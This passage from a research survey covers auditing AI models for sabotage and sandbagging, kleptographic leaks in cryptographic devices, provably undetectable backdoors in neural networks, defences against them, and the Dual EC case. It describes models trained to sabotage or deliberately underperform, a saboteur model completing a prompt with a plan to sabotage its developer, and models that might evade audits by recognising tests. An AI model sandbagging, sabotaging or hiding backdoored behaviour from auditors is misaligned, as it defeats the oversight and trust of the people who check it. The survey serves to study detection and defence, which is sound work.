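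Averages are a poor way to find rare sabotage. If a model commits sabotage in 1% of conversations, the average score barely changes, but 300 conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one example. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores, which took only two hours because the software had already narrowed them down.

### Underperformance that looks like honest failure

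*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance, for instance on a test of dangerous abilities. When a model does only a little worse than it could, no single wrong answer is clear evidence of sandbagging, because any one could be an ordinary mistake. The reviewer has to judge whether the model's overall results are worse than its true ability. Treutlein and colleagues say they haven't seen their automated auditors investigate sandbagging effectively.

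In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute ran auditing games in which a red team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify which ones. The blue team could question the models, examine their internal workings and train them further. It also knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, which a real auditor might not, but it still couldn't reliably tell the underperforming models from the benign ones.

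Further training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring out the sandbaggers' full ability, but some benign models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A developer could give every model this training to measure its ability accurately, but the results wouldn't show which models had been deceiving people.

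### Planted test models and accidental flaws

Many people who audit models worry less about someone planting a harmful aim than about training producing one by accident. Researchers use planted behaviour as a substitute because they need to know the right answer to calculate a detection rate. But Sheshadri and colleagues found large differences in detection between models that had the same hidden behaviour but were trained differently. Detection rates for planted behaviour are therefore not a safe guide to how easily auditors would find behaviour that arose by accident.

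Training a flaw into a model can also leave clues that an accidental flaw wouldn't. One model that Anthropic trained as a saboteur completed the prompt "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to sabotage the company. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that such outputs may come from the way they trained the models. Microsoft's scanner has a similar weakness. It looks for memorised poisoned examples, and a model that learned a flaw from ordinary data may have none.

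Accidental flaws could be easier to find in other ways. Nobody chooses a rare trigger for them or uses cryptography to make them provably undetectable, as a skilled person planting a flaw could. They may also show up in many situations, like a classifier's reliance on grass. Even the planted saboteurs misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which was unintended and made Bowman's job easier. But a capable model with a harmful aim could make up for this by recognising when someone is testing it, which none of the three saboteurs was trained to do.

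Researchers can also test detectors on behaviour that they didn't plant. Haselhorst and colleagues tried theirs on Qwen2.5, a public Chinese model, to see whether it would rank politically censored topics first. It scored 0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order, but only 0.30 when they measured the differences in another way. The test was small, because only two of the 518 groups of prompts were relevant. The researchers also suspected censorship beforehand, so they knew which groups should come first.

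## Proofs about cryptographic devices that leak secrets unnoticed

Certain altered devices encrypt or sign messages correctly but also leak the user's secret key to whoever altered them. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test of the outputs can expose these devices. A poor detection rate for planted bugs is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that nobody has built the right tool yet. Angora, for example, found most of the planted bugs that earlier tools had missed.

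The first such results use *public-key cryptography*, in which each person has a public key and a matching private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only someone with the private key can decrypt it. The owner can safely publish the public key as long as nobody can work out the private key from it in a reasonable time. Digital signatures use the same kind of key pair. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

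### A leak that only the planter can read

In the mid-1990s the US government was promoting Capstone, an encryption chip whose workings users could not examine. In *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography*, Young and Yung (1996) asked whether anyone should trust it and showed how the maker of such a device could use cryptography against its owners. They called this subject *kleptography*.

One earlier, cruder way to steal keys was to make every device draw its "random" numbers from the same secret starting value. But anyone who opened a single device would find that value and could work out other customers' keys too. Young and Yung's planter instead puts a public key in the device and keeps the matching private key somewhere else. The device encrypts its owner's secret with the public key and hides the result in its normal output.

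In *Kleptography*, Yung lists three goals for the planter. Only the planter should be able to obtain the secret, nobody else should be able to detect the leak from inputs and outputs, and a person who opens the device should still be unable to read what it has leaked. That person may well discover that the device runs the wrong algorithm, but the only key they find is the planter's public key, which can't decrypt the leaked data. Yung recalls that some critics dismissed the idea as theory because plenty of easier attacks existed.

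A year later, Young and Yung gave a formal definition in *The Prevalence of Kleptographic Attacks on Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*. The altered device must accept the same inputs as the published design and produce outputs that fit the same specification. It contains the planter's public key but not the private one. The planter can easily extract the secret from the outputs, but nobody else can distinguish them from an unaltered device's. Even someone who finds the alteration and understands exactly how it works can't determine the device's past or future keys.

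Whether a leak is detectable can depend on what the tester knows, and a device's owner can detect some leaks that outsiders can't. Young and Yung's first attack on the ElGamal signature scheme had this weakness. Owners can use their private keys to recover the supposedly random numbers behind their signatures, and after a few signatures they would notice a pattern.

The strongest version of the definition lets users take the device apart between uses. They then know that it can leak. But if it leaks only some of its keys, they can't tell which, so a cautious user would have to replace them all.

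These leaks can also be fast. Gus Simmons had shown earlier that a device using DSA, a US standard for digital signatures, could leak about 14 bits per signature. Young and Yung showed that an altered device could leak its owner's whole private key in two signatures, along with 160 bits of other data. Whoever altered the device could recover the key by intercepting two ordinary signed messages, without further access to the device.

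### What "undetectable" means

Cryptographers measure a tester by how differently it treats altered and honest devices:

advantage = | Pr(tester flags an altered device) − Pr(tester flags an honest device) |

The first probability is the detection rate and the second is the false-alarm rate. When the two rates are equal, the advantage is zero and a flag carries no information. This is true of a tester that flags every device, even though its detection rate is perfect, and of one that flags devices by tossing a coin.

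A leak is undetectable if every efficient tester's advantage is *negligible*. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, such as the square or cube. An advantage is negligible if, as keys get longer, it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. With long enough keys, an efficient tester therefore can't make up for a negligible advantage by repeating the test.

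### Why a working test would break the encryption

Suppose a device's output should include a randomly chosen number, and an altered version of the device puts encrypted text there instead. With a suitable encryption method, the text looks like random noise to anyone without the planter's key. Anyone who could tell the two devices apart without that key could therefore also tell encrypted text from noise, which the encryption is supposed to prevent.

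The proof shows that a working tester could be used to break the encryption. Suppose a tester flags 60% of altered devices and 50% of unaltered ones. An attacker who wants to know whether a string is encrypted text or noise can put it where the device's random number belongs, run the tester, and guess "encrypted text" if it flags the device. If both cases are equally likely, the attacker will be right 55% of the time instead of 50%. Cryptographers consider this kind of encryption broken if any efficient method keeps such an edge as the keys get longer, so if the encryption is sound, the tester can't exist.

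This argument shows that detecting the leak is at least as hard as attacking the encryption. It doesn't prove that the encryption is sound, and the evidence that attacking it is hard is mostly that many people have tried and failed.

### Opening the box

These results concern reviewers with only black-box access. A reviewer who reads the code may see the change at once, since an unmodified program would not need a stranger's public key. Comparing the code with a reference copy would show every altered line. In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) describe a successful leak as one that forces reviewers to inspect the program's internals, because observing its behaviour won't help.

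How much protection this gives depends on whether anyone can take the device apart. Young and Yung were mainly concerned with tamper-resistant hardware, which makers seal to stop thieves from reading the keys. The seal also stops owners from checking the algorithm. Young and Yung argue that people should trust a device because of who made it, not because it is hard to open.

Software is easier to inspect, but Bellare and colleagues think an altered algorithm could go unnoticed even in public code. Encryption libraries such as OpenSSL are very complex, and few experts review them. A subverted compiler could also add the change after experts have reviewed the code.

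The proofs also assume a tester who sees what the device outputs but not how long it takes or how much power it uses. An altered device has to do extra calculation, so the power measurements that chip inspectors use might reveal it. The proofs don't address whether they would in practice.

### Encryption that makes random choices

Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance prompted Bellare and colleagues to study *symmetric encryption*, in which the sender and receiver share one secret key. They imagined a planter who replaces the encryption program in something like a web browser and then collects its users' traffic in bulk. The receiver's unaltered program must be able to decrypt the replacement's messages, or people would quickly notice a problem.

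Many encryption schemes choose a fresh random number for each message. Without it or an equivalent, identical messages would produce identical encrypted text, and an eavesdropper could tell when a message was repeated. Bellare and colleagues proved that a planter can use this randomness to leak the key. Their most general attack works on almost any scheme that makes random choices and stores nothing between messages, even if it uses only about seven random bits per message. With a 128-bit key, the planter can recover the whole key from about 128 intercepted messages, whatever they contain.

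The tester in these proofs has more information than most real users would think to use. It may know the users' own secret keys, and the only thing it lacks is the planter's key. For one of the leaks, the proof limits the tester's advantage to at most

*q*² / 2^*n* + *ε*,

where *q* is the number of user keys in the test, *n* is the key length in bits, and *ε* is the advantage that a comparable attacker would have in distinguishing the planter's cipher from a random function. For a billion users with 128-bit keys, the first term is about 3 × 10^−21. Nearly everything therefore depends on *ε*, the strength of the cipher.

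A simple test that the definition leaves out can expose that same leak. If a user resets the system, a supposedly random number can appear a second time, which would almost never happen with a program without the leak. Even then, the user might blame a faulty random-number generator. Bellare and colleagues also describe leaks that this test doesn't detect.

A tiny advantage means that no efficient test of the outputs will work, but they also warn that a large one means only that some test would work, and users probably wouldn't know what to look for.

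### Leaving only one valid output

Bellare and colleagues then proposed an encryption scheme with *unique ciphertexts*, which a planter couldn't subvert in this way. For any key, message and position in the conversation, the receiver's program will accept at most one encrypted text as that message. Decryption fails unless an altered program sends the same text the honest program would have sent, which tells the planter nothing extra.

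They proved that even a planter who knows the secret key built into the altered program has exactly zero advantage in distinguishing its output from honest output. This is a stronger kind of result than the proofs about leaks. The proof relies on counting the valid outputs, so it needs no assumption about which mathematical problems are hard.

Even if the honest program is *deterministic*, meaning that it makes no random choices, the receiver might accept several encrypted texts for the same message, and an altered program could leak secrets by choosing among them. Sender and receiver also have to keep track of their place in the conversation to hide repeated messages without random numbers. These changes look practical, since Bellare and colleagues show how to convert several widely used schemes while keeping them efficient. They blame the problem partly on protocols that leave choices open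 for the convenience of vendors or as a political compromise.

The guarantee assumes that every message from the altered program decrypts correctly. But a planter could make the program misbehave only when it encrypts one message chosen in advance, which random testing would almost never hit. If the assumption is relaxed slightly to allow this, no scheme meets the definition. The planter must get the victim to encrypt the chosen message, so the method is less suited to collecting everyone's traffic. A tester with the user's key can also catch it by checking the actual messages and encrypted texts afterwards, since the trigger must appear in the traffic to do any harm.

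Bellare and colleagues also acknowledge that encryption is usually one part of a larger protocol, and that other parts may still contain random numbers that could carry a leak. They note that a program could also leak the key through tiny delays between messages, even if every message is the only valid one.

### Checking the parts against a specification

Designers cannot remove randomness from programs that create keys, because a predictable key protects nothing. Bellare and colleagues had assumed that users' keys were generated honestly. In 2016 Alexander Russell, Qiang Tang, Moti Yung and Hong-Sheng Zhou dropped that assumption and supposed that the planter supplies every component, including the key generator. *Cliptography* calls this planter "proud-but-malicious", because the planter wants to break the system without getting caught.

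The tester in their model, called a watchdog, compares the planter's programs with the published specification. In the basic version it does this once, before anyone uses the programs, and sees only their inputs and outputs. A system counts as secure if some watchdog leaves the planter with either a more than negligible chance of detection or a negligible advantage in breaking the system.

The watchdog can run a deterministic component on typical inputs and compare the answers with the specification. If the component is wrong on 1% of those inputs, 1,000 random checks will miss the problem only about once in 23,000 tries. A component that is wrong on a single secret input will pass, so the watchdog can guarantee only that the component is almost always right. The watchdog can also run a source of random numbers twice and look for repeats. This prevents the planter from reliably predicting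 the numbers, though it doesn't show that they are truly random.

These checks would not be enough without a change to the design. Cryptographers have long distrusted unexplained constants, so they often take them from a source that nobody controls, such as the digits of π. Russell and his co-authors apply a similar idea to parameters and keys. The system puts the planter's value through a *hash function*, a public function that scrambles its input so that the output looks random, and then uses the result.

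A backdoor can work for only a small share of the possible parameters, because otherwise the honest design would also be insecure. The hash function maps the planter's value to an effectively random one, which almost certainly falls outside that share. The planter can even write the hash program, because it is deterministic and the watchdog can check it.

In the design for key generators, one component produces a random string, the system hashes it, and a separate component turns the result into a key. The watchdog can compare everything after the random string with the specification, so the planter can do little except tamper with the random source. Hashing the string disrupts most of what they could plant in it.

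Using these ideas, Russell and his co-authors built key generators, a random-number generator and a signature scheme that resist this kind of planter. The signature scheme needs a more powerful watchdog that also reads the public messages while the system is in use. They hash the random-number generator's parameter at the start because earlier work showed that no public function can reliably clean the output of a generator with a backdoor like the one suspected in the Dual EC standard.

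Hashing still leaves the planter some freedom, because an altered random source can try several strings and keep one whose hash suits the planter. The 2016 proofs therefore cover randomised programs only when they run once, for example to create a key. In *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*, Russell, Tang and colleagues later extended the defence to public-key encryption, which makes new random choices for every message.

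Users of such a system must still trust that the specification has no backdoors, that the watchdog is honest, that the programs they run are the ones it tested, and that the components do not change their behaviour after the test. Yung warns that a real attack might begin only once a system has been working for a while. The proofs also treat the hash function in the specification as perfectly random, which no real function is. Bemmann, Chen and Jager conclude in *Subversion-Resilient Public Key Encryption with Practical Watchdogs* that resisting a planter who can alter anything seems to require some trusted components or a special architecture.

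The planter's advantage in all these results comes from choices that nobody can check, mainly random ones. Better testing from outside the device doesn't remove that advantage, but a better design can, much as banning look-alike cells helped chip inspectors more than a sharper microscope would have. The designers have to act before anyone builds the device, though, and they have to find every remaining choice.

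### If the hard problems become easier

Every proof that a leak is undetectable assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, which nobody has proved. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so nobody planted them in a particular program.

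The companies describe no immediate threat to the public. They say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

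The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who says he was briefed and tells people to assume that "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" is affected. These are the most widely used kinds of public-key cryptography, and kleptographers have built leaks into both.

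If Prince is right, such leaks could become readable by people other than the planter. Someone who opened an altered device and found the planter's public key might be able to work out the private key, then decrypt leaks in outputs recorded years earlier. The planter can't strengthen leaks already recorded. But the same discovery might expose the users' own keys, in which case an attacker wouldn't need the backdoor. A planter could also build new leaks on post-quantum encryption, because the definition of undetectability isn't tied to any one hard problem.

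The leaks that Bellare and colleagues studied can use a symmetric cipher such as AES, the most common one, instead of RSA or elliptic curves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than full AES. It also reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Neither attack affects systems in use, so the published results give a reviewer no new way to detect a leak that relies on full AES.

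## Proofs about backdoors that no test of a neural network can find

A dishonest company that trains neural networks can use cryptography in much the same way as a dishonest device maker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir imagine a bank that pays such a company for a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tries it on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few small details of any application so that the classifier approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants.

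Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two theorems about such backdoors. Both compare the altered classifier with one that an honest company would have produced by the same training method. A backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient tester can tell the two classifiers apart noticeably better than by guessing, which is roughly what the word means for cryptographic devices.

### A trigger that only the planter can sign

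The first theorem concerns testers with black-box access and applies to every training method, as long as *one-way functions* exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The assumption is mild because most of cryptography already depends on it.

The idea comes from digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce. The altered classifier gives the same answers as the original except on inputs that contain a valid signature from the planter. A tester would therefore have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Running more tests doesn't help, and the accuracy figures look normal because real inputs almost never contain a valid signature by chance.

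Reading the weights doesn't help the tester find a triggering input either, because checking a signature takes only the public key. Even someone who has seen many altered applications can't alter a new one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*. It would benefit the dishonest company, because its customers couldn't set up a rival service.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the signature check itself is hidden. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) say in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that a reviewer with white-box access can easily discover it. Like someone who opens an altered encryption device, that reviewer knows a backdoor exists but can't use it. Knowing it exists is reason enough for the bank to reject the classifier.

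### When the tester can see every weight

In the second theorem, the tester has all the weights and the training data, and still can't detect the backdoor. The theorem covers a training method called *random Fourier features*. The network has a single hidden layer between its input and output. The weights of that layer are random numbers that never change, and training only adjusts how the network combines the layer's results.

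The planter runs this method correctly on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. The replacements look random but contain a faint pattern, which someone with the key can use to reverse the classifier's answer. Anyone who could detect the pattern without the key could also solve certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve, and much post-quantum encryption relies on their difficulty.

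This backdoor is easier to copy than the first one. Anyone who sees a single application before and after the change can work out how to alter all the others.

It also gives the planter less power than the theorem might suggest. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently find even stronger manipulations of the same classifier. The tampering stays hidden, but the key gives the planter little advantage if outsiders can do better without it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had not analysed what an outsider could do.

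They also proved a version for another simple kind of network, which has one hidden layer of units called ReLUs. This proof relies on the difficulty of *sparse PCA*, which here means detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Eggen and colleagues point out that this guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic one. The tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but perhaps not fast enough to count as negligible. A reviewer who could examine many networks from the same planter might in principle gather enough evidence to detect the backdoors.

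The theorems also imply that examining a finished classifier is not enough to certify that it resists *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a mistake. Even if a training method always produced resistant classifiers, a planter could make one that looked the same to every efficient tester but could be fooled on every input.

### Undetectable compared with what?

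Large language models have many layers, and ordinary training changes the weights in all of them, so the second theorem doesn't apply to them. Later researchers have extended the proofs to more realistic networks, but each extension has its own restrictions.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that works with any training method, provided the developer *obfuscates* the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is very hard to understand. Companies might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The backdoor then stays hidden even from testers who have all the weights, and it is also non-replicable. A version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

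The type of obfuscation in this proof is far too inefficient for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The proof also assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models. At present, an obfuscated network would stand out, and a buyer could refuse it.

Bogdanov and his co-authors proved that a deep network can contain a backdoor that even testers with unlimited computing power can't find. Their proof requires that the first layer be random and fixed and compress its input, that the later layers not stretch or shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. The planter can make a large change to the network's input while barely changing its output, whereas the 2022 backdoors use a small change to flip the answer. Bogdanov and his co-authors suggest that developers could use the same mechanism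 to prove that they trained a model.

Their altered and honest networks are not quite identical statistically. If *n* numbers enter the first layer and *m* come out, the best tester's advantage is roughly

√(*m* / *n*),

ignoring constants and logarithms. In their small demonstration network, 784 numbers enter and 256 come out, which gives about 0.57. The researchers left the exact figure for later work, but a value anywhere near that would hardly count as undetectable. By the same rough formula, reducing the advantage to 1% would take a layer that compresses its input 10,000-fold.

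In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in already trained image classifiers, which are closer to the networks people use. They proved that detecting these backdoors is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. The altered classifiers were between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which a buyer might notice.

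That proof compares the altered classifier with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original itself. Eggen and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce such a copy. Choudhary and colleagues had justified the choice in their paper by arguing that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector should accept it as clean. That is a fair standard for a public library that takes models from strangers. But a reviewer who has the original weights would see that someone had changed them, and could reject the model without knowing whether the change hid a backdoor.

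Eggen and colleagues also planted backdoors in modern image classifiers, but they only conjecture that these are undetectable. They argue that every trained network already contains directions that a planter can exploit, so the planter can strengthen one of these instead of adding a new one. None of the five defences they tried disabled the backdoor without making the classifier useless. These results are weaker evidence than a proof, since another defence might work.

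| Result | Networks covered | Testers who fail | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theorem of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Any classifier | Efficient, black-box access | Proof, if one-way functions exist |
| Their second theorem | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | Efficient, with weights and training data | Proof, if lattice problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that its developer obfuscates | Efficient, with weights | Proof, if one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist |
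| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a fixed random first layer | Even unlimited, with weights | Proof; the planter's extra power depends on lattice problems |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Efficient, with weights | Proof, compared with a noisy copy, if sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | Modern image classifiers | Efficient, with weights | Conjecture and experiments |

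None of these proofs shows that a planter can hide a backdoor from white-box review in a large language model trained in the usual way. Eggen and colleagues mention one attempt with language models, by Draguns and others, in which no efficient tester can find the backdoor's trigger, even with access to the weights. But a tester may still be able to detect that the model has a backdoor.

All the white-box proofs require even a network without a backdoor to contain something that looks random or unreadable, such as random weights, added noise or obfuscated code. The planter hides the backdoor there. As with encryption devices, the planter's advantage comes from choices that nobody can check.

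If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out an efficient test that finds every backdoor in every kind of network. But a proof that such backdoors exist doesn't show how many there are or how hard they are to plant. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think the signature backdoor is simple enough that it could be practical. The white-box versions require control over how the network is made and, in some cases, tools that are still too slow to be useful.

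Someone who only slips documents into the training data has much less control. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect such poisoning to usually fail their test of undetectability, because statistical methods can detect its traces. So the 250-document backdoors are probably not provably undetectable, and finding a poisoned model with Microsoft's scanner doesn't contradict the theorems.

### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

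The bank might demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training method on the agreed data. This isn't enough on its own, because the planter in the second theorem also uses the agreed method and data. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers used in training or check where they came from. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues add that this works only if the bank is buying computing power, because a bank that is paying for expertise may not know which training method to ask for.

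The bank could instead train the classifier a little more to try to disrupt the backdoor. But the 2022 paper proves that a planter can rebuild any network, at a similar size, so that it gives the same answers and *gradient descent*, the standard training procedure, leaves it unchanged. A signature backdoor in such a network would survive, although the bank would have reason to be suspicious if training changed none of the weights. The paper leaves open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training.

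A third option is *smoothing*, in which the bank adds random noise to several copies of each application and averages the classifier's answers. Small changes to the application then make little difference. But a planter who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding enough noise to block those might make the classifier useless.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a later paper by Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, presents a more ambitious method based on a 1980s idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on 15% of questions, scattered at random. Someone who wants *x* + *y* can pick a random number *u*, ask for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then ask the program to add the two results. The *u* cancels out. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the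 time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes mistakes as rare as the user wants, without revealing which questions the program gets wrong.

The same trick can work on a classifier or another model if the true answers follow a suitable pattern. Suppose house prices depend almost linearly on a list of measurements. To price one house, the defender picks two random points on a line that passes through it, runs the model on those points and extrapolates from the two predicted prices. This can work even if the planter has corrupted the model's outputs for that house and every similar one, which would defeat smoothing. The planter can't corrupt the outputs at most random points without ruining the model's overall accuracy, which the buyer can easily check.

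For such linear relationships, the defender needs no new data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of measurements. Learning the relationship from scratch would take more data as the number of measurements grew. But extending the line magnifies errors. With *n* measurements, the basic method guarantees an answer within a chosen margin only if the model is usually accurate to 1/(20*n*) of that margin. For 100 measurements, guaranteeing a price to within $20,000 requires a model that is usually within $10. An improved version magnifies errors much less, as long as the noise in the true prices isn't chosen maliciously.

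The researchers also have a method that produces a complete clean model when the true answers follow certain other patterns, such as shallow *decision trees*, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. They call the method secure because the result is almost the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, so someone who planted one can't use it to control the new model.

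The methods for cleaning a model depend on the true answers having the right structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that if the answers follow no pattern, cleaning the model takes about as much data as training a new one. Their methods cover fairly simple mathematical relationships, and language is much more complicated. They call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work for real models.

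### A game with one suspicious input

A reviewer may not have to judge the model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a detector that watches the model in use and has to say whether a particular input is the trigger. The 2022 theorems don't rule this out, because their testers have to judge the model without being shown a triggering input. The researchers, from the Alignment Research Center, define the task as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

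1. The planter, who knows the detector's method, chooses where inputs come from and picks an honest function from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from those inputs selects the trigger.
3. The planter picks another function from the class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger but agree with the honest function on all but a small fraction *ε* of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the detector gets the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. The detector can examine the whole function and must say which pair it has.

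The trigger in step 2 has to be random. If the planter knew it before choosing the honest function, they could choose one that already gave an odd answer on that trigger, then "alter" it by removing the oddity. The honest function would then look like the backdoored one, and the detector could not tell them apart.

With unlimited computing power, the detector's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules that approve anyone whose income is above some cutoff has a VC dimension of 1. A suitable cutoff can approve or reject any single applicant, but no cutoff approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer one.

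In such a rigid class, the planter can change the answer for one applicant only by moving the cutoff past that person's income, which also changes the answer for everyone in between. If *ε* is one in 1,000, the planter can do this only when the random trigger falls very close to the cutoff, which happens in at most about two games out of 1,000.

For more flexible classes, the detector can learn a new function from the suspect function's answers on a random sample, then compare the two functions on the suspicious input. It repeats this many times and takes a vote. Each sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible detector's chance of losing is proportional to *d* × *ε*, until the detector can do no better than guess. With the constants in their proof, the detector wins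 more than 99.8% of games when *d* = 100 and *ε* is one in a million. When *d* = 100,000 and *ε* is unchanged, the proof guarantees nothing better than a coin toss.

The general strategy takes exponential time, so a real detector couldn't use it on a large problem. An efficient detector can still win if functions in the class can be learned efficiently from examples. But an efficient detector fails for general circuits, meaning programs of manageable size built from simple logical operations, if one-way functions and the strong form of obfuscation exist. The planter changes the answer on a single input and obfuscates the result, and no efficient detector can then do noticeably better than guessing. The planter's advantage here comes entirely from the limit on the detector's computing power, because a detector without that limit would win almost every time.

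Decision trees are much easier to defend. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer reached after 20 yes-or-no questions applies to only about one input in a million. A planter who wants to change very few answers usually has to put the trigger at the end of a long series of questions. The detector can count the questions and flag the input if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one ordinary input in 1,000 would need 20 or more questions, so false alarms are rare. This check takes no longer than running the tree once and is faster than any method that first has to learn the function.

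Christiano and colleagues are interested in this game because of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it notices signs of training and behave differently when it doesn't. In that case nobody picks the trigger at random. A detector that learns a new function may also fail, since a similar learning process produced the deception. They have more hope for detectors that examine how a model reached its answer, as the one for decision trees does, but they have few examples so far.

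A developer looking for deception in a model they trained has a record of the whole training process, including the data, which the detector in the game lacks. In the proof about circuits, the detector could easily find the trigger if it had the secret that the planter used to build the altered function. Christiano and colleagues think the training record might similarly be enough to find a model's trigger, even if the finished model is unreadable.

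## Backdoors found in deployed cryptography and software

The best-documented suspected backdoor in real cryptographic products is probably Dual EC, a random-number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed and three standards bodies adopted. Encryption programs make their secret keys from such numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can usually read the messages.

### Two points and a missing number

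A generator of this kind keeps a secret number, called its *state*, and uses it to calculate each output and then the next state. The outputs must not reveal the state, because anyone who learns it can calculate every later output (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015, *Dual EC*). Attackers can see some outputs because programs send some of their random numbers over the network unencrypted.

Dual EC uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added, so 3Q means Q + Q + Q. Multiplying Q by an enormous number *s* is easy, but working out *s* from Q and the result is infeasible. The generator's state is such a number *s*. At each step, the generator outputs the horizontal coordinate of *s*Q with 16 bits removed, and the horizontal coordinate of *s*P becomes the next state.

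An eavesdropper who sees the output can't work back to *s*. But someone who knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q doesn't need *s*, because

*d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P,

and *s*P gives the next state. For example, if *d* is 3 and *s* is 5, the output comes from 5Q. Tripling that gives 15Q, which is the same point as 5P. The missing 16 bits only mean trying up to 65,536 possibilities.

Some such *d* exists for any P and Q on the curves in the standard, so the risk is that someone knows it. If Q came from a random process, finding *d* would mean solving the infeasible problem. But a designer who picked a secret number and multiplied P by it to get Q could easily calculate *d*. The points look the same either way, and the standard didn't explain where Q came from, so a reviewer could read the whole specification, understand the danger and still not know whether anyone held the key, as in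 the kleptographic devices that Young and Yung described.

Someone who broke this kind of cryptography today could calculate *d* and read old traffic, but that would not show whether the NSA had ever known *d*, because *d* exists either way.

### Suspicion in 2004, removal in 2014

Dual EC appeared in a draft US banking standard in June 2004. That October, John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, emailed Don Johnson, who was working on the draft, to ask where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was essentially "the public key for some random private key". He added that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q in a neutral way and had forbidden him to discuss it publicly. That private key is what someone would need to use the backdoor. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he hadn't seen why this was significant at the time.

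Other people on the committee had noticed the backdoor. By January 2005, two employees of the cryptography company Certicom had described it, and ways to prevent it, in a patent application. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the committee that year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices needed them.

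Kelsey recalls in his slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that this "didn't seem like a real threat". The committee let users generate their own points, but only products that used the NSA's points could get US government certification. The international standards body ISO adopted Dual EC in 2005. NIST followed in June 2006, although two papers that spring had shown that Dual EC's output was slightly biased.

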